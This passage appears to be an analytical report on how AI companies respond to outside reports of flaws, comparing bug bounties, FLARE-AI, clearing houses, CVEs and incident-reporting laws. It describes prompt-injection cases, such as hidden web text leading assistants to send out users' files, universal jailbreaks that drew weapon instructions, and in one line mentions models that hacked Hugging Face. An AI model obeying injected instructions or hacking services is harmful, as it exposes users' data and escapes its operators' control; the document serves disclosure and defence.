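Concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose a flaw or stay silent, depending on its audience. Someone who uses a chatbot at home may be alarmed by a security notice, while a company's security team may distrust a supplier that never publishes one. Microsoft sells Copilot to many such teams, which might explain why it issues public identifiers, but not why its subsidiary GitHub issued none for a tool that programmers use. The habit of issuing identifiers for conventional software flaws may matter as much as reputation. The Next Web mentions three public identifiers (CVEs) for flaws in another Anthropic tool, a server that connects models to code repositories. Those flaws let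 attackers insert backdoors, which looks more like an ordinary software vulnerability than Guan's prompt injection did.

### Outside pressure and Anthropic's two programmes

Government pressure influences a vendor much more than ordinary publicity does, because a government can take its product off the market rather than just embarrass it. Fable 5 is the clearest case. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic spent weeks negotiating with the White House and the Commerce Department before the export controls were lifted.

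Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so the severity of the flaw can't explain the effort the company put into fixing it. The loss was now certain, because both models were unavailable until the government was satisfied.

Companies can also act without pressure. OpenAI opened its bounty for hijacked agents in March 2026 and doubled its reward for biological jailbreaks that year, and no government is known to have demanded either.

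Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the strength of outside pressure explains why Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is open while its programme for biological jailbreaks is closed. They say the severity of the risk can't account for the difference.

The dates support half of this explanation. The cyber programme followed the government's action, but Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for model safety when it announced a new round in August 2024, almost two years before Fable 5 was suspended. The pressure of June 2026 may explain why the newer programme is open, but it doesn't explain why the older one was invitation-only. Anthropic may have kept it that way only because nobody pushed for a change.

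One possible explanation for the differences is the danger of the material. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that publishing software vulnerabilities does more good than harm, because defenders learn what to fix. Publishing a model's detailed answer about a pathogen has no comparable benefit, but it is less clear whether the same is true of publishing the jailbreak itself. Anthropic's severity scale rates a cyber jailbreak as more severe once the technique is public, but the company still lets finders publish.

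Danger also doesn't explain why a participant may need permission to warn OpenAI or Google, which would want to block the same technique. In its earlier policy for conventional vulnerabilities, Anthropic asked finders to report separately to every affected AI company. Under the biological programme's terms, participants may say little more than that the programme exists and that they belong to it, while Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. Anthropic is probably better able than most participants to judge what is safe to publish, but the terms also let it decide what the public learns about its own failures.

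Money might also explain some of the difference. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks, so it can offer participants money in return for their silence. The cyber programme pays nothing, and few people would give up their right to publish without being paid.

These explanations could all be partly right. If a government suspended a model over a biological jailbreak and Anthropic still kept its programme closed, the danger of the material would look like the better explanation. If Anthropic allowed participants to warn other vendors without such a crisis, that would count against the idea that it becomes more open only under pressure.

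### Too few people to answer

Some of these outcomes may reflect a company's limited capacity to review reports rather than a decision about the flaw. An overworked reviewer might close a valid report because it is hard to check, and another reviewer might accept it a week later. If capacity were the main problem, mistakes would be most common during surges in reports and for unfamiliar kinds of flaw, regardless of who could be harmed.

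Bugcrowd's rejection of PromptArmor's report and GitHub's two different answers to Guan both look like this kind of mistake. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research on conventional bug bounties in which finders consistently complained about delayed responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback. An AI company's late reply may therefore reflect a common problem with bug bounties.

But most of the documented silences came before the flood of machine-written reports. A shortage of reviewers also can't explain why OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware, because the reviewers had already done their work by then. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a company decides how many people to hire for its safety mailbox. If it leaves the mailbox understaffed for a year, it probably doesn't think the replies are worth much. In the terms of the model, the company gains little more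 by telling the finder, so it gives nobody the job of doing it.

No single explanation fits all the cases. How easy a flaw is to fix and who owns what is at risk predict fairly well what companies fix and which reports they accept. These factors are much worse at predicting what companies announce, since Microsoft and OpenAI have behaved differently after similar leaks of users' email. That difference probably comes from something about the companies, such as their customers or habits, rather than from the flaws.

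### How far the cases can be trusted

Researchers are more likely to write about a vulnerability report that went badly than one that went well. Suppose that companies handle 900 of 1,000 reports well and 100 badly, and that researchers publish accounts of 2% of the good experiences and 30% of the bad ones. The public would then see 18 good cases and 30 bad ones. Companies would appear to mishandle more than 60% of reports, when the true figure was 10%. These numbers are invented, but nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

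Other biases make the companies look better, because security firms usually wait for a fix before they publish and participants in the private bounties can't publish bad experiences. Many of the cases from 2023 and 2024 come from individuals and academics, while many of the later ones about ChatGPT and Copilot come from security firms. Some of the apparent improvement between the two periods could be due to this change in who was writing.

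With only a few dozen cases, it is also hard to tell the six overlapping explanations apart. For example, OpenAI might have reopened PromptArmor's report to protect its reputation or to correct an overworked reviewer's mistake.

Many of the accounts come from only one side, such as Barton-Cooper's account of his exchange with xAI and Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Companies rarely publish their side of a dispute, so a researcher may present a misunderstanding as neglect without being corrected.

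A complete record of what companies did would still leave their motives uncertain. After OpenAI backed California's AI safety law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to prevent a catastrophe, hinder competitors, or look responsible after its models had hacked Hugging Face. All of these motives would lead to the same public statement. The motives are just as unclear when a company fixes a vulnerability without announcing it. Internal messages would be better evidence of why it kept quiet, but outsiders seldom see them unless a lawsuit makes them public.

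## What would make companies answer more reliably?

Reports have gone wrong at different stages. Flesch tried several addresses without finding anyone who would take his report. PromptArmor found the right channel, but a reviewer there misjudged the flaw. Barton-Cooper wrote to the address xAI had chosen and got only an automated receipt. OpenAI fixed the flaw Radware reported but didn't tell Radware. A better form might have helped Flesch, and an appeal might have helped PromptArmor, but neither would have made xAI write back. Most proposed remedies change where a report goes, how it is graded or what the public learns, and very few require the vendor to reply.

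### One report through FLARE-AI

Academics and security specialists released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, on 1 July 2026. It is meant to let researchers report a flaw to many companies with one form instead of a separate form for each. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, who helped build it, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in separate forms to warn a dozen companies about one flaw could take a day or more.

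Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes assistants from three companies send out their users' files. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. This researcher answers no, yes and no. The first two answers determine which questions come next, so the researcher is then asked about attackers. A yes to the third would have stopped the submission and brought up advice on which authorities to contact, because possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence.

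Only six fields are required, but a researcher can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces the report in JSON-LD, a format that other programs can read and sort. It does not store reports centrally, so the researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone. For researchers who do want to send the report, the tool suggests recipients based on the products listed in it, and the researcher chooses among them. In this case, the suggestions would be the three vendors, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public incident databases.

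A report to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, its case management platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public note. These steps could be the most valuable part of the route, because CERT/CC can check for the same weakness in products the researcher never tried and can publish even if the companies don't respond.

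Only part of this worked at launch. Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demo that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file, so the researcher might still have had to send the file to all three vendors by hand. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the project early-stage and dependent on labs choosing to engage. There are no confirmed figures on how many reports it has delivered since July, or how many got an answer. Security researchers tried early versions before the launch on real flaws they had found, but those sessions tested whether the form was easy to use, not whether recipients replied.

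According to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, reports meant for CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, must go through a separate new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old platform. Unless FLARE-AI connects to both, a researcher who wants both organisations to act will have to file two reports.

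Easier reporting can also bring companies more worthless reports. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* says that Apple, after receiving too many AI-written reports, now caps how many a researcher can submit and enforces a 30-day wait. The cap kept an Italian startup from reporting a serious flaw. If one form can send each report to 12 companies, 100 worthless reports could require 1,200 reviews. A coordinator who checked them first would have to read only 100. Specialists cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* also expect FLARE-AI to struggle with irrelevant reports, and think it needs the backing of organizations with enough authority to validate cases.

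### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of the work that vendors now do on jailbreak reports. It would accept reports year-round, after checking who the finders were. Its staff and outside specialists would grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the leading labs helped to write. They would then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish and collect a reward from a fund the labs paid into. For each model, the organisation would publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long the fixes took.

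*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to everyone affected. The newer proposal adds a shared reward fund and published totals. If such a body had existed in October 2025, a chemist could have checked the weapon instructions that Barton-Cooper got from Grok, and xAI would have heard about them from an institution instead of a stranger. xAI could still have ignored the notice, but the published totals might have shown that its model had an unfixed jailbreak.

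One objection is that the clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models, along with the dangerous answers that prove they work. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of flaws is a target for attackers, and FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports. A clearing house couldn't avoid keeping them, because it would have to examine the answers and host data for training filters. It could delete each answer after grading it, but that would make a later appeal harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic already hold similar material from their own bounties, so the added danger is mainly in putting several companies' weaknesses in one place.

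The plan also depends on the vendors' consent, and a company that neglects its safety mailbox has little reason to join. CERT/CC can already notify companies and publish without their agreement. When it did so with the two 2025 jailbreaks, one of the seven vendors it listed provided a written statement. A clearing house funded by the labs would also have to worry about offending them.

If 1,000 reports arrived in a year and each took a specialist one day, grading them would take four or five full-time staff. Rewards for fifty universal jailbreaks, at OpenAI's current top rate of $50,000, would add $2.5 million. Large AI companies could afford this, but they might not agree on how to divide the cost. If they split it equally, a company with strong safeguards would pay for reports about competitors with weaker ones. If each company paid for the jailbreaks in its own models, those with the weakest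 safeguards would gain the most by staying out.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, already runs something similar on a smaller scale. Its AI security team, 0DIN, pays researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* also advertises a version for businesses that includes nearly 500 test attacks from the bounty that are not yet public. A clearing house could earn money this way without asking the labs for it. But its customers would hold unpublished attacks, and their early access would be worth more the longer publication took. That seems a poor arrangement for anything involving biological weapons.

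On 14 July 2026, the American government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as a way to screen the growing number of reports written with AI and remove duplicates. Participation is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for it were overblown. Gold Eagle might speed up a report like Flesch's, but it would not help with one like Barton-Cooper's.

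### Grades that a finder can challenge

A company could improve its grading without waiting for a clearing house. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the decision would appear in published statistics. A company could still call a serious jailbreak minor, but people would notice if it did so often.

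Longpre and colleagues mention a trial of independent appeals at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants were told what a model was supposed to do, submitted statistical evidence of its flaws, and could take disputes to an independent panel. This is easier to arrange at an organised event, where everyone knows the rules beforehand, than with a company that never agreed to them.

Researchers and companies also need a shared way to measure vulnerabilities. Mozilla has published a library that scores the prohibited content in a model's answers, and both sides can run it. Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is broader and measures how much an attacker gains. Neither tool shows whether a recipe for a weapon would work, so a chemist or biologist would still have to read the answer.

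An appeal would most help finders like PromptArmor and Guan, whose valid reports reviewers closed at first. Someone who never received a decision would have nothing to appeal. The process could therefore treat, say, 30 days of silence as a refusal, which the finder could then take to the panel. Similarly, American freedom-of-information law lets a requester go to court once an agency misses its deadline.

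### Publishing that a report exists

Publishing early notices, as Google's Project Zero does, is an easier way to put pressure on vendors. Each notice names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but includes no technical details.

A similar list for AI could have shown from October 2025 that xAI had received a report of a universal jailbreak. Customers and journalists could have asked about it ten months before Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their article. The vendor can't block such a notice unless the finder has signed a secrecy agreement. The notice probably wouldn't help attackers much, since they already assume that most models have jailbreaks. A notice about a data leak would be riskier, because attackers would learn which product to examine.

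A harder problem is that most finders lack the record that makes people believe Project Zero. The researcher who thought in 2025 that OpenAI was leaking transcripts was sincere but mistaken. A public list that anyone could add to would soon contain many such mistakes and some fabricated reports. The list would work better if a coordinator such as CERT/CC reproduced each flaw before listing it, although that would take staff time and delay the notice.

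A CVE identifier also creates a public record, usually when the details of the flaw are published. Since 2024, the CVE programme has told issuers not to refuse an identifier merely because a product runs in the cloud or uses machine learning. Issuers still decide whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability, so OpenAI can exclude jailbreaks without breaking the programme's rules.

Identifiers suit some AI flaws better than others. ShadowLeak affected one product between known dates, and an identifier would have helped the product's users check whether they had been exposed. An identifier is less suitable for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the vendor may change the model the next day. Customers would also learn very little if each of 200 jailbreaks had its own identifier. One identifier for a class of jailbreaks might be worthwhile, especially for downloadable models, because old copies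 stay vulnerable.

A vendor that issues CVE identifiers for its own products can avoid publicizing a flaw by not issuing one. The researcher who found the flaw can ask CERT/CC to issue one instead. The flaw would then be on public record, but the vendor might still not reply to the researcher.

### What the law requires

Several laws require companies to report incidents to an authority. The deadlines below come from the laws themselves, except those for the Cyber Resilience Act, which come from *Policy Pulse*.

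| Law | What the company must report | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and severe security incidents | European authorities, with a warning in 24 hours, a notification in 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
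| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours |

These duties mostly begin once something has gone wrong, but independent researchers usually try to report flaws before that happens. Radware saw no sign that anyone had used ShadowLeak, and nobody is known to have built a weapon with Grok's instructions. If the same two reports arrived in December 2026, they probably wouldn't trigger any of the deadlines in the table. When a report does trigger one, the company has to write to the authority but has no obligation to the researcher.

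Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes a little closer. It sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. It also lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties among the ways to monitor a model after release, but a company could have a channel and never answer the reports it receives. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy. This requirement seems to cover a coding agent installed on a laptop more clearly than a chatbot on a website.

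California's law requires large AI developers to answer reports of danger from their own employees, but not from outsiders with the same evidence. Developers must let staff who work on safety report dangers anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which may help someone whom a company has ignored, but only if the harm has already occurred.

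Illinois took a different approach by requiring independent audits in SB 315. If an auditor asked to see the log of outside reports, the company would have to explain any it had never answered. Expecting that review could give the company a reason to reply, even if the researcher never heard about the review itself.

House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises another bill before Congress, from June 2026, that would have NIST, the national standards agency, set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. That could give companies common definitions. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a compulsory scheme, also for reports to the government.

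### Which remedies leave vendors free to stay silent?

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Can the vendor still ignore the finder? |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Finding the right channel | Yes |
| Clearing house | Channel, grading and publication | Yes, though the finder would hear from the clearing house |
| Public criteria with an appeal | Grading | Yes, unless silence counts as a refusal |
| CVE from a coordinator | Publication | Yes |
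| Early notice of a report | Publication | Yes, but other people can see that a report exists |
| Laws on incident reports | What authorities know | Yes |
| Duty to reply | The reply itself | No |

Going public can pressure a company to answer if it cares what its customers think. OpenAI answered quickly several times after a researcher went public. This approach is less certain to work on a company that already has a poor reputation for safety, or whose customers don't follow security news.

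The US government's rules for its own agencies are a model for a duty to reply. Civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies, as Longpre and colleagues note. The 2020 CISA directive behind this requirement tells agencies to say when a finder can expect an acknowledgement, and to set target times for acknowledging a report, assessing it and telling the finder the outcome. A similar rule would require AI companies to reply without forcing them to fix anything or agree with the finder.

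A loosely worded duty to reply would produce more automated replies like the ones Flesch received. For a reply to be useful, someone who had read the report would have to write it and state whether the company accepted the report and whether it had made a fix. Companies would also need permission to send a standard answer to obvious spam, or answering it would take up staff time needed for real reports. Lawmakers could address the fear of lawsuits by barring courts from treating an acknowledgement as an admission of fault.

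Companies could do most of this without a law. Many already promise a response time in their policies, but outsiders can't tell whether they keep the promise. If a company published the share of reports it had answered on time, including those sent to its safety mailbox, researchers could check the figure against their own experience, and large customers could write the promised response time into their contracts.
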